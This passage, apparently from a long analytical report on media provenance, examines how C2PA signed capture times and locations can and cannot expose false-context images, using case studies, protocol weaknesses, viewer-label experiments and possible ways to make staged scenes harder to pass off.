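The largest baseline is *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of 135,838 fact-checks. A few date back to 1995, but most appeared after 2016. About 80 per cent of the most recent claims involved images, video or other media. False context was the most common type of image manipulation that the survey classified, and the picture itself was often unmodified. AI-generated content was rare until spring 2023, when it rose sharply.

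That rise has continued. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026), which counts articles by fact-checking organisations across Europe, reported that 252 of 1,605 articles, or 16 per cent, concerned content that AI had created or manipulated, a record at the time. The total includes claims made only in text. If 80 per cent of the articles involved media, as in the older survey, AI would account for about a fifth of those (252 ÷ 1,284). The rest would include false context, ordinary editing, and genuine videos of people saying false things, so the figure does not directly show how many involved false context.

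ImageWhisperer, a website that collects fact-checks, has an undated count of 392 claims from two weeks. It lists 66 cases of out-of-context media and 45 of old media passed off as new. These 111 cases of false context make up 28 per cent of all claims. AI-generated images account for 53 claims, and 105 claims involved AI in some way.

This count is small, and an AI model assigned the categories. The site's sources also lean towards a few large organisations. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* draws on 41 sources through a Google database, with 273 reviews from Snopes and 240 from Lead Stories, both American. Still, the older survey and the newer count both suggest that false context is a large part of the problem, and that a tool that only rules out AI images would not address it.

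When the United States attacked Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, EDMO recorded both AI-made and out-of-context videos and images about the operation. Looking for signs of AI would not have helped viewers recognise that the older, genuine clips were out of context.

### What a time or a place can refute

Let L be the earliest time at which a recording could have been made, and U the latest. If a caption says that the recording shows an event at time e, then the caption is false when

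e < L or e > U.

The bound U exposes a caption that presents old footage as new, because the caption dates the event later than U. New footage can also be presented as old, perhaps to suggest that a building was already in ruins before a battle, and L exposes this because the claimed date is earlier than L.

A C2PA record can contain several times, and they are not equally reliable. The device may record the time from its own clock, which could be wrong. An independent time-stamp is more reliable, but it shows only the latest time the signature could have been made, because a signature that existed at noon could have been made at any earlier time.

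A time-stamp can be enough to expose a false caption on old footage. Suppose a phone films a flood on 3 March, signs the video and obtains a time-stamp the same day. On 10 November somebody posts the video with a caption saying the flood happened the day before. The time-stamp shows that the recording existed eight months before the supposed event, so a reader can tell the caption is false without knowing anything about either flood.

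A signed location can expose a false caption in a similar way. If the signed position is accurate to within 20 metres and lies 50 kilometres from the place in the caption, the caption is wrong. The error may be an honest mistake, but a newsroom would know to ask about it.

Signed time and place are good for catching particular errors in a caption, but a match does little to confirm its story. A caption that gives 3 March and the right town will match the signed data even if it falsely attributes the flood to sabotage.

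### Apple's two time bounds

Apple's Reference Image, the camera mode that signs pictures in the iPhone 18 Pro's sensor, supplies both L and U. The phone regularly requests signed time tokens from Apple and keeps the latest one as the lower bound for the next picture. After the capture, it requests another token as the upper bound. The capture must have happened between the two, because the phone already held the first token when it took the picture and Apple could stamp the picture only once it existed.

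Suppose the phone receives a token at 14:05. The photographer takes a picture of the burning car at 14:12, and a second token arrives at 14:13. The signed record then shows that the picture was taken between 14:05 and 14:13.

- A caption that says the car burned at 16:30 is false, because the picture already existed at 14:13.
- A caption that puts the fire at 13:00, and says that the picture shows it starting, is false too.
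- A caption that says 14:10 passes, although it is two minutes out.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how recently the phone received its last token. Apple says that this happens every 15 minutes on average across the world, depending on the network. If the tokens came exactly 15 minutes apart, a picture taken at a random moment would have a lower bound 7.5 minutes old on average. Irregular gaps make this worse, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap. If half the gaps lasted 5 minutes and half lasted 25, the average age would be

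(5² + 25²) ÷ 2 ÷ (2 × 15) ≈ 10.8 minutes.

For most news, either figure is more than precise enough.

The bounds become much looser without a network. If a photographer loses the signal at 09:00 on Monday, takes the picture at noon and reconnects at 18:00 on Thursday, the interval lasts 81 hours. This is fair to somebody working in a town whose network has failed, but it also helps somebody who keeps a phone offline on purpose so that Monday's picture still fits a caption about Thursday. Viewers need to see the whole interval, because software that displayed only the later time would make the picture look three days newer than it is.

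Gregory praises Apple for not relying on location, which he considers inaccurate and a possible threat to the photographer's privacy. Without location, the signed time bounds cannot expose a caption that gives the right hour but the wrong city.

Nor do they help against recapture, since a new picture of an old photograph gets new bounds.

### The Donbas videos

In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, dates inside video files exposed two false stories. On 18 February, Denis Pushilin and Leonid Pasechnik, who led the Russian-backed breakaway regions of Donetsk and Luhansk in the Donbas, posted video addresses on the messaging service Telegram. They announced the evacuation of civilians to Russia and presented it as an urgent response to an imminent Ukrainian attack. The files contained creation dates of 16 February.

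On the same day, separatist channels published a video that supposedly showed Polish-speaking saboteurs trying to blow up chlorine tanks near Horlivka. Its file data pointed to 8 February, ten days before its release. Investigators, including Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins, also traced explosion sounds in the video to a recording of a Finnish military exercise that had been on YouTube since 2010.

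None of this metadata was signed, and anyone with common software could have changed it. It was persuasive because it undermined the story of the people who published it, and they had no obvious reason to plant a date that did so. A wrong clock could have produced such a date by accident, but that was harder to believe when two leaders in different cities had files from the same early day. Metadata showing 18 February would have been very weak evidence, since a forger could have typed that date in.

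Signed time would have ruled out a faulty clock and countered any claim that hostile researchers had altered the files. An independent time-stamp from 8 February on the saboteur video would have put the upper bound U ten days before the claimed attack. A lower bound of 8 February alone would not have helped, because a video made on 18 February would also fall after that date.

The separatists left the dates in, but a forger who knows about signing would be more careful. The simplest change would be to publish the video without credentials. The forger could also film on the claimed day, which would fit a signed time-stamp but leave no time to prepare or to repeat a bad take. Keeping the phone offline would give the forger more time. Filming an old video as it plays on a screen would give it a new date, though the depth checks described earlier might detect the screen. Signing would thus have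 made this lie harder to tell, but only in a signed file.

### Charleroi and Molenbeek

Giovanni Troilo, an Italian photographer, won first prize for a story on contemporary issues in the 2015 World Press Photo contest. The series, *The Dark Heart of Europe*, portrayed the Belgian city of Charleroi as a place of decay. Its mayor, Paul Magnette, complained to the organisers that the pictures distorted the city.

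The picture that drew the most attention showed a couple having sex in a car at night. The man was Troilo's cousin, who had agreed to the picture, and Troilo had put a flash inside the car. World Press Photo examined the complaints and at first let the prize stand. Then it learned that another picture, of a painter at work with live models, had been taken in Molenbeek, a district of Brussels some 50 kilometres from Charleroi. Troilo confirmed this, and World Press Photo withdrew the prize because he had supplied misleading information.

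A signed location would have settled the question about the painter's picture in seconds. It might also have prevented the false caption, since an honest photographer with hundreds of images to caption could have noticed the mistake before submitting the picture.

A signed location would have confirmed what Troilo said about the picture in the car, but the argument would have continued because critics objected to the flash and to a relative's part in the scene, which location data does not record. A photographer who wanted to mislead a jury about the place could switch location off before taking the picture, as many do for ordinary reasons. Few professional cameras had a built-in satellite receiver in 2015, so a missing location would have looked normal. A photographer could also keep the location and write a vaguer caption, such as "Belgium's industrial decline", that covers both places.

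### Times and locations that others can change

So far the signed facts have been reliable, but C2PA's present rules do not always make them so. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used formal methods to test how C2PA handles time. In this approach, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and look for any sequence of steps that lets an attacker break a stated goal. One goal was that the camera and the validator should agree on the trusted time of the signature, and the paper reports that they can fail to agree.

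Somebody can replace the time stamp and every check will still pass, because the device signs its record before the time-stamp authority stamps the signature. The stamp goes into a part of the record that C2PA calls an unprotected header, which the device's signature does not cover. When the researchers replaced the stamp on an image, validators displayed the altered date without any sign that it might not be the original.

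An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement obtained in this way would be later than the original. It would be true in the narrow sense that the signature did exist on the later date, but it would move U later. If somebody replaced the flood video's 3 March stamp with one from 10 November, the recording would no longer contradict a caption about 9 November. The weakness therefore most helps people who present old footage as new, which is the lie that time-stamps are best at catching.

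A valid time-stamp can also make a false claim look true. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a doctored picture of a lottery ticket that shows the winning numbers and carries a valid time-stamp from hours before the draw. The C2PA verification tools that Buchanan could find raised no warning.

Golaszewski and colleagues found a simpler problem with location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The researchers changed the position in a photograph from this phone, and a validator called Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. To a viewer, the altered position appeared to have the same protection as the picture.

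The gap exists because a photographer may want to delete the location later, for example before publishing a picture of a witness's home, and deleting protected data would break the signature. C2PA has allowed devices to leave ordinary metadata out of the hash since version 2.2, released in May 2025, but this lets anyone change the location as well as delete it. The researchers instead recommend extra signatures. If the phone signed the location separately, the photographer could remove it without invalidating the rest of the record, but a substitute location would fail its own signature check.

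They also suggest putting a signed time in the record before the device signs it, so that the device's signature covers the time too. Apple's design similarly includes both of its time bounds in the signed data.

According to the researchers, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. The flaws they demonstrated that month included the replaceable time-stamp and the open GPS field. Neither C2PA nor Google seems to have published a reply.

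Signed times can also become harder to verify as they age. The researchers cite an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Recycled footage is usually old, so its signed record may have expired by the time someone needs it to show that the footage is not new.

Google chose a different method for the Pixel 10, which generates its own time-stamps and so can add them offline. A viewer then has to trust the phone's clock and security instead of an outside witness. When the software engineer Tim Bray tested the phone for a conference talk, its time-stamp showed up as "untrusted" (Bray, 2025). Buchanan is highly sceptical of the design, though he has not examined it.

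### False positions and missing ones

Even a fully protected location is only as accurate as the position the phone calculates from satellite signals, with help from nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. The ordinary civilian GPS signal is unsigned, so a transmitter can imitate it, which is called spoofing. Software on the phone can also report a position the phone did not measure. The camera would sign a false position from either source just as it would a correct one.

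Spoofing can also harm honest people. During the Gaza war, Israeli interference with satellite navigation caused phones in Israel to show their location as Beirut's airport. A genuine video of a rocket strike in Haifa, filmed during such interference, could carry a signed position in Lebanon. Anyone who treated the signature as decisive would wrongly call an accurate caption false. A conflict between the signed position and the landmarks in a picture is therefore a reason to investigate both the position and the picture.

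Missing locations are far more common than false ones. C2PA makes location optional, and an editor may remove it if the new record declares the removal. According to C2PA, the label of a removed assertion shows what kind of information it held. Viewers can therefore learn that someone removed metadata, but not why.

A missing location is only weak evidence of a false caption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 signed photographs have captions that name the wrong place, and that the location is withheld from 95 per cent of those photographs and 60 per cent of the rest. About 48 misleading photographs and 570 honest ones would then lack a location, so its absence would raise the chance of a wrong place from 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent. Newsrooms that rejected every picture without a location would mostly reject honest ones, including some from people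 with good reason to fear being found.

### Credentials lost on the way

Most people see a recording on a social platform or in a group chat, and by then its signed time and place are often gone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip C2PA credentials. Platforms re-encode files mainly to save storage and bandwidth, so the signed time and place can disappear without anyone intending to deceive.

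Removing a record deliberately is easy. C2PA acknowledges that its standard offers no protection against complete removal. In a test by Android Authority, an ordinary metadata tool erased the credentials from a photo edited with AI on a Pixel 10, along with all its other metadata. The tester thought the missing metadata looked suspicious, because a real photograph usually has at least a date and a camera model. That is a fair inference about a file that comes straight from its maker, but on a platform that strips metadata from every upload, genuine photos lack those details too.

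Support is spreading, though. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that Google's Android messaging app now shows the credentials of photos, video and audio that people send. To see them, a user has to press and hold the item, open its information page and find the entry on how it was made. The app does not determine whether an item is real, and it shows no credentials for a file that arrives without them.

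The losses multiply. Take the 45 cases of old media passed off as new in ImageWhisperer's count, and imagine a future in which 20 per cent of such recordings came from signing devices, 90 per cent of those included a trusted time, and 30 per cent kept their credentials until the repost. Then

45 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 2.4,

so signed time would expose two or three of them. These percentages are guesses, and better platforms could raise the last one considerably. A watermark that leads back to a stored record could help as well.

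The first percentage will take longer to rise. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with C2PA signing. Footage of earlier wars, floods and riots has no capture credentials and can't gain them later, because a signature added today would prove only that the file exists today. For years, much of the footage available for reuse will predate capture signing. Reverse image search, which finds earlier copies online, will remain more useful for that material.

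### When time and place are right

Even if a signed video has a narrow time interval, a correct position and a caption that agrees with both, three kinds of false context can still go undetected.

The caption may name the wrong person. Suppose a phone records police leading a man to a car on a street at 22:10. Someone posts the clip and misidentifies the man as a local politician who looks like him. The signed time and place could help only if the politician can prove that he was somewhere else at 22:10. If he lives around the corner, he may have no such proof, and the accurate time makes the accusation look better researched.

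The caption may also give the wrong cause, as with the burnt-out car. The explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023 is a closely studied example. Hamas blamed an Israeli air strike, and Israel blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Live television pictures showed a bright object breaking up in the night sky shortly before the blast, and many analysts took it for the failing rocket. Nobody seriously disputed when the pictures were made or where the camera stood. But the New York Times compared several videos and concluded that the object had come from Israel, was about two miles from the hospital, and probably had nothing to do with the explosion. Human Rights Watch later found, from this and other evidence, that the likely cause was a misfired rocket of a kind used by Palestinian groups. A signature on the television pictures would not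 have changed this reasoning, which depended on other cameras, flight paths and marks on the ground.

Selective framing and cutting may be the hardest to detect, because every detail in the recording can be accurate. In January 2019 a short clip from the Lincoln Memorial in Washington showed a student in a "Make America Great Again" cap smiling, face to face with a Native American man who was beating a drum. Many viewers believed that the students had surrounded and mocked him. Longer recordings showed that members of another group had shouted insults at the students before the drummer walked up to them. People still disagree about how the students behaved. The clip's date and place were correct, but it left out much of what is in dispute.

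C2PA can help with a cut made after filming, because an editing program that follows the standard keeps the camera's original record, which includes a hash of the full video. If someone later publishes a supposed full version, anyone can compute its hash and check whether it is the file the camera signed. Until then, the record cannot show what the removed footage contained.

If the person with the phone started filming a minute late, or stood where a wall hid half the street, no fuller original exists. The signed record then covers the whole recording but not the minute before it. Another camera may have caught that minute, or a witness may remember it.

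## What do viewers take a provenance label to mean?

Someone scrolling through a news feed sees an icon or a few words, such as "Captured with a camera", rather than the hashes, certificates and time bounds in the signed record. That label is accurate for the photograph of the burnt-out car, but it misleads viewers who take it as support for the caption too.

No published experiment seems to have put a valid camera credential on a staged or miscaptioned picture and measured how many people believe it. The closest evidence comes from studies of credentials on genuine news pictures and studies of how AI labels affect unlabeled pictures. Both suggest that some viewers read more into a label than it supports.

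### The wording

Sony is the most explicit about what its label leaves out. Photographers who use its Camera Verify service can post a link to a report. The report can show that a camera took the picture, that the subject was three-dimensional, and who took the picture and when. Sony's footnote says the service does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true", which correctly separates the capture claim from the caption claim. But the footnote is on a page that sells the service to photographers, under the headline "A clearer basis for trust in your work", and viewers have little reason to visit it. Photographers also choose much of what a report displays. Sony requires some items, but if the date is optional, someone passing off last year's fire as today's could leave it out.

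Apple promises "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera". In everyday speech, "a real photograph of an attack" also implies that there was an attack, and Apple's opening remarks about photographs as proof encourage this reading.

YouTube shows the label "Captured with a camera" in a section called "How this content was made", which viewers find by expanding a video's description. To get the label, a video must carry C2PA data and have no edits to its sound or picture. A staged clip filmed in one take can therefore qualify, but a truthful news report with added narration cannot. YouTube warns that somebody could film a screen showing synthetic content, and that camera makers' defences against this vary, but its explanation of the label doesn't mention staged scenes or false titles. Google Photos labels ordinary Pixel 10 pictures "Media captured with a camera", and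 Google also shows which company signed the information.

C2PA's *User Experience Guidance for Implementers* advises app designers against "definitive claims about an asset's authenticity". It recommends four levels of detail:

1. An icon or short text shows that credentials are present and whether they are valid.
2. A summary gives the signer, a trusted time if there is one, and how the file began.
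3. A fuller view shows the editing history and earlier files.
4. A specialist tool shows everything, for journalists, forensic experts and lawyers.

At the second and third levels, C2PA wants apps to separate facts "Recorded by the capture device" from those "Entered by the creator". This would help a viewer if someone typed a false place into the manifest. It wouldn't help with a caption in a social media post, and viewers who look only at the icon would miss the distinction.

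Some advocates have been less careful than this guidance. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that promotional material and public statements have sometimes overstated what C2PA delivers, so policymakers and the public may trust it too much. Even Microsoft's researchers are inconsistent. Young and colleagues state that valid provenance data does not prove content true, but they also call for "certifying reality itself". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist and a co-author of the report, has had to keep reminding lawmakers that the labels show where something came from, not whether it is true.

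### Credentials on genuine news pictures

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports an experiment from October and November 2024 in which 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway each saw six news previews. Three came from an outlet with high public trust, such as BBC News, and three from one with low trust, such as The Sun. Below the picture, participants saw either no label, a Content Credentials logo, a summary with the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described edits and checks. They then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

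| Label below the picture | Clarity about the picture's origin and edits | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average rating) | 3.12 | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source, date and place | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The full panel raised trust in the outlet by half a point, about half the gap between the low-trust and high-trust outlets. The logo alone had a much smaller effect, and in the United States it did not raise trust at all. The labels raised trust slightly more for the low-trust outlets than for the high-trust ones.

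Participants were right to feel better informed about the pictures' origins. The rise in credibility is harder to justify, because the credibility measure combined ratings of how fair, unbiased and accurate the outlet's pictures were, and a credential doesn't establish any of those qualities. In the researchers' analysis, higher credibility accounted for the whole effect on trust in the outlet.

Some of the information in the labels wasn't real. Where an outlet had not published a detail, Trattner and colleagues supplied one, and they used standard placeholder text for the edits. Participants had no way to check any of it, so they were responding to the appearance of documentation.

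All the pictures were genuine, and most of the stories were about finance or economics. The experiment therefore can't show how a credential would affect belief in a false caption. If people responded the same way to a miscaptioned picture, a label that was accurate about the file would increase their trust in the picture's publisher.

*Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, by Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment on what people thought the label meant. The 202 participants, in Britain and the United States, chose and read articles under invented newspaper names. One group saw no labels and another saw a simplified C2PA label. The other two saw the researchers' own "Image Trust Score" with a grade of A, one group in colour and the other in black and white.

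All three labels significantly raised trust in the article, although they described only its picture. Trust in the picture itself rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. When participants later chose the label's meaning from a list, 44 per cent picked "How trustworthy the article is". The researchers marked that answer wrong and accepted "How trustworthy the image is", though even that overstates what a camera credential can certify if the picture might be staged.

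The 44 per cent figure needs some caution because it covers all three labels and each group had only about 50 people. Two of the labels were called trust scores and displayed a top grade, which encourages the misreading, so the share for the C2PA label alone could be lower or higher.

Only 4 per cent of people who saw the C2PA label opened the explanation, compared with 2 and 6 per cent for the other two labels. If people behave similarly elsewhere, nearly all of them will miss anything that C2PA's guidance places behind the icon, including the distinction between what the camera recorded and what a person typed.

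In a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues with 595 social media users in the United States and Britain, provenance information led people to doubt deceptive media, particularly when it showed that somebody had combined two or more images or videos. A staged photograph straight from the camera has no such edit in its record. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, some participants also disbelieved honest media because they doubted the provenance information itself.

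### Pictures without a label

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw the same label with some errors.

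Participants rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims illustrated by AI pictures when the pictures were labelled and 82.1 per cent when they were not. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made pictures. The paper's statistical model implies that, for a typical participant and post, the chance of rejecting such a claim fell from about 72 to about 68 per cent, a loss at least as large as the gain. People were also less willing to believe true claims illustrated by AI pictures when the pictures were labelled.

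On a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where guessing scores 0, participants without labels scored 0.47 and those with labels 0.41. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, but the labeled group did worse. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had hoped that labels might make people think harder about whether a claim was true. Instead, people seem to have used them as a shortcut, treating "AI" as a sign of a false claim and no label as a sign of a true one.

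*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested AI labels on 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones, which included AI fakes, by about a fifth as much.

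The second effect is small, and the participants were young and well educated, with an average age of 31. But they answered a question about the event, not about how the picture was made. A label about how pictures were made therefore changed beliefs about what had happened, even for pictures without the label.

Both experiments used AI labels, and a camera label might have the opposite effect. If viewers get used to seeing "Captured with a camera" on genuine pictures, they may start to suspect genuine pictures that lack it. Young and colleagues expect that this could happen as credentials spread, and they worry about people who film human rights abuses without tools that attach them. In the small news experiment, people chose among four articles at a time, two of them labelled, and the labels did not significantly affect their choices. This suggests that readers aren't yet avoiding unlabelled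 pictures, but few people know the labels well enough to notice when they are missing.

Viewers also get conflicting advice. YouTube says that a missing camera label doesn't mean that anyone modified the video. C2PA's deployment guidance advises organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". Caution makes sense for a newsroom that can call the photographer. If ordinary viewers apply the same rule to a feed, they will mostly distrust videos from honest people with older phones.

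### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for a manipulation that makes genuine media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear genuine. They call these attacks sociotechnical because the attacks exploit both weaknesses in the tools and how people understand and trust them.

Suppose that somebody wants to discredit a genuine photograph of the burning car. The attack takes four steps:

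1. They open the photograph in an editing program with AI features.
2. They use its erase function to remove a bottle from the pavement.
3. The program adds a watermark and a signed record that AI modified part of the picture, which is true.
4. They post the new version on a platform that reads only the watermark and labels the picture "AI-generated".

If a photo of a car fire is labeled as edited because someone removed a bottle from it, viewers may conclude that there was no fire. Young and colleagues propose that verification sites show where in the picture the edit lies, with a small copy of the original beside it, so that anyone can see that the car was there all along. In its guidance, C2PA similarly objects to the phrase "Made with AI" because it doesn't distinguish a fully generated picture from a lightly edited one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used that phrase but switched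 to "AI info" because people complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures.

In the reverse attack, a forger strips the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated picture, for example with help from a screen capture. The forger then adds an assertion that a camera took the picture and signs it with a certificate stolen from a genuine device. A validator with an up-to-date list of trusted signers can reject the file once somebody has reported the theft. Until then, even a strict validator may show the picture as a camera capture. Young and colleagues also want labels to reflect how well a device protects its signing key, so that viewers don't trust a weakly protected signature as much as a strongly protected one.

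These remedies work by revealing a problem with the file or its signer. A staged photograph, or a genuine one with a false caption, can produce the same false belief with no stolen certificate to revoke and no edited area to highlight. A better display could help in these cases only if it drew attention to what the signature does not verify, and the low number of clicks suggests that the label itself would have to do this.

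### A filter for 1,000 pictures

How much harm this misunderstanding does depends on which misleading pictures still get through. Suppose that people offer 1,000 pictures as proof of something. All the numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- 500 pictures are true, with accurate captions.
- 300 are AI-made or edited to deceive.
- 150 are genuine photographs with false captions.
- 30 show staged scenes.
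- 20 are recaptures.

Half the pictures mislead. Now suppose that a platform accepts only pictures with a capture signature, that every camera signs, and that nobody gets a signature onto an AI-made or edited picture. The 300 fakes disappear and 700 pictures remain, of which

(150 + 30 + 20) ÷ 700 ≈ 28.6%

mislead. But if forgers respond by photographing 100 of the 300 fakes from a screen, the share rises to

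(200 + 100) ÷ 800 = 37.5%.

The effect of the rule on viewers depends on how they read the label. Suppose there are 500 true pictures and 500 misleading ones, and that before the rule viewers believed a random half of each. Now they take every signature as proof that the caption is true. If all the true pictures and 200 of the misleading ones are signed, viewers believe all 500 true pictures and fall for 200 misleading ones instead of 250, so the rule helps even the most trusting viewers. If 300 misleading pictures are signed, most signed pictures are still true, but viewers fall for 50 more misleading ones than before the rule. They would have to doubt at least a sixth of the misleading signed pictures to fall for no more than 250.

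The least realistic assumption is that every camera signs its pictures. If only one camera in five did, 100 true pictures and 40 misleading ones would pass. Misleading pictures would still make up 28.6 per cent of those that passed, but the platform would have turned away 400 true ones.

Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that industry-wide adoption of Microsoft's approach would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public with manipulated content. According to The Decoder, he accepts that skilled individuals and governments could get past the tools, but thinks the tools would still remove a good share of misleading material.

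This is a strong argument if most deceivers make little effort. If only 10 of the 300 fakes were rephotographed from a screen, 210 of 710 pictures would mislead, or 29.6 per cent, barely more than with no recaptures. Like a spam filter that misses some spam, the label could still be useful at that rate.

But a false caption takes even less effort than an AI fake, and false captions account for 150 of the 200 misleading pictures that pass the filter. Someone who can no longer post a generated picture of a riot can post a genuine one from another city, without needing a screen or a camera. If 100 of the people posting AI fakes switched to signed photographs with false captions, the misleading share would again be 37.5 per cent.

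For now, the shortage of old signed photographs limits that switch. As the supply grows, a platform could make it harder by printing the signed date next to the caption, along with the place if the photographer chose to share it. If a two-year-old photograph were captioned "today", readers would see the old date beside it. C2PA's guidance puts the trusted time in the second-level summary, where few people may look.

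## What further recording would make staging harder?

A label can only display what a device recorded, and the activist who towed a wreck into a side street can produce the same record as an honest witness. Engineers could make devices record more in several ways, some of which would make staging much harder than others.

### Before and after the chosen moment

The Baltimore police officer's re-enactment failed because the camera had kept the 30 seconds before he pressed record. A phone that signs photographs could similarly save a minute of video before and after each photograph, hash each second separately, and sign one list containing those 120 hashes and the photograph's hash. The photographer could then publish only some of the seconds, and a viewer could check each published second against the list and count the missing ones. Apple's Reference Image covers much less, since Apple (2026)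 describes it as confirming what the sensor saw "at the moment of capture".

The extra footage might show somebody scattering the bullet casings, or something a misleading clip left out, such as smoke coming from under the bonnet a minute earlier. Footage from afterwards may be just as useful, because it could show someone who was playing dead getting up.

But a stager who knows that the phone keeps only a minute of footage can arrange the scene and wait a minute before taking the picture. Actors can lie still for that long, and the activist could tow the wreck into place at dawn and photograph it at noon. Saved footage therefore mostly exposes people who stage something without planning ahead, as the officer did.

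Stagers can also repeat a scene and publish only the best take. A device could reveal this by including in each signed record the number of recordings it had made that day. If a frightening clip turned out to be the tenth of the same length within an hour, an editor would ask to see the other nine. Honest photographers also take many pictures, so a high number would only be a reason to ask. A stager could keep the number low by using several phones.

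### Several angles from one camera

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones. If the camera keeps facing the same way, the shift in pixels is

shift = f × b ÷ Z,

where f is the focal length measured in pixels, b is how far the camera moved and Z is the distance to the object. Take f as 3,000 pixels and a step of half a metre. A real car five metres away shifts by 300 pixels, and a house 25 metres away by 60. If both are only pictures on a television two metres away, they shift together by 750 pixels.

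A signed sequence from a moving camera can therefore expose a flat screen without a depth sensor. It can also work beyond the roughly eight metres that Liu and colleagues measured for phone depth sensors, since an object 50 metres away would still shift by 30 pixels. A forger with money could get around this by using a wall of LED panels that redraws the background as a tracked camera moves, as film studios already do. Doing the same for a phone takes far more work than pointing it at a television.

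When a camera moves through a staged street, objects shift correctly in the frame because the street is real. The movement still makes staging harder because it shows more of the surroundings. It would reveal that a film set has only a front, or that a tow truck is parked just outside the original frame. The activist would have to prepare the street from every side, or choose a street where nothing needs hiding.

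### Instructions during filming

A phone could also tell the person filming to do something unpredictable, such as "move round the object now". *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) proposed a similar idea before phones could sign recordings. It suggested using a beacon, a public source of random numbers, to influence the scene during filming. For example, a projector might show a pattern on the wall that depends on the latest numbers, or an interviewee might have to touch their nose or blow soap bubbles at times set by the numbers. The equipment would send hashes of the recording to public archives every few seconds.

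The random numbers show that the recording was not made before they were generated, just as a newspaper does in a kidnapper's photograph of a hostage. The archived hashes show that it was not made after they were archived. A forger has only the few seconds in between to fake a convincing reaction. Apple's two time tokens set similar bounds, but they are in the file's data, so a viewer has to trust the phone. Bennett put the random signal into the scene itself so that the recording could be trusted even if the camera's maker and operator could not. Software that alters faces in live video has since weakened the assumption that nobody can fake a reaction that quickly.

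*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* uses a challenge and response to check that a camera is looking at a live eye. According to the 2026 paper, a replayed video fails because the recorded eye responds to an old challenge, and a live deepfake fails because it responds too late.

Suppose that an instruction has four equally likely forms and the phone gives five in a row. A recording prepared in advance matches them all with a probability of

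(1 ÷ 4)⁵ = 1 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

Challenges, such as asking someone at the scene to walk round a wreck, test whether the scene is live, which a staged scene also is. An activist standing beside a real wreck in a real street can comply just as an honest witness would, so a correct response doesn't change the odds that the scene was staged.

Such challenges don't always stop recaptures either. Movee, an early system for phones, showed a target on one side of the screen and asked the user to move the camera towards it during a six-second check. *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism* (Rahman, Azimpourkivi and colleagues, 2017) describes how to beat it. The attacker points the phone at part of a projected video, makes the requested movement, and then frames the whole projection for the rest of the recording. Spreading the challenges over the whole video would block this attack, but someone filming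 a shooting is unlikely to have time to follow instructions.

### Data from the phone's other sensors

ProofMode is a phone app that grew out of signing tools WITNESS built with the Guardian Project, which makes privacy software. Alongside each photo or video, it saves a signed record that can include the time, the phone's model and location, the network, and nearby mobile masts. Users can turn off location and network data.

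These readings mainly help against misleading context, because viewers can compare them with one another. If interference with satellite navigation gave a video shot in Haifa a signed position in Lebanon, a list of nearby masts would support an honest caption placing it in Haifa. Someone faking the location would need to invent a position and a matching list of masts.

The phone's motion sensors provide a different check, because the movement in a video should match the movement of the phone. Rahman and colleagues built a system called Vamos that compares the two. They tested it on 160 videos against attackers who claimed someone else's video as their own and had to supply matching motion data. Vamos correctly classified more than 93 per cent of whole videos.

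Surprisingly, Vamos caught every attack that copied the video's movement exactly into the motion data, because real sensors never match a video perfectly. Videos filmed by someone standing still were also harder to fake than expected, probably because hands shake slightly.

The most effective attack needed only two stacked phones. The attacker played the stolen video on the upper phone and moved the stack by hand to follow it, while the lower phone recorded the motion. When Vamos had not been trained on this attack, it detected only 23 per cent of the fake six-second segments. In the tests with unfamiliar attacks, it also wrongly flagged between 9 and 44 per cent of genuine segments. All these attackers were faking a recording, which a stager doesn't need to do.

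### A code in the lighting

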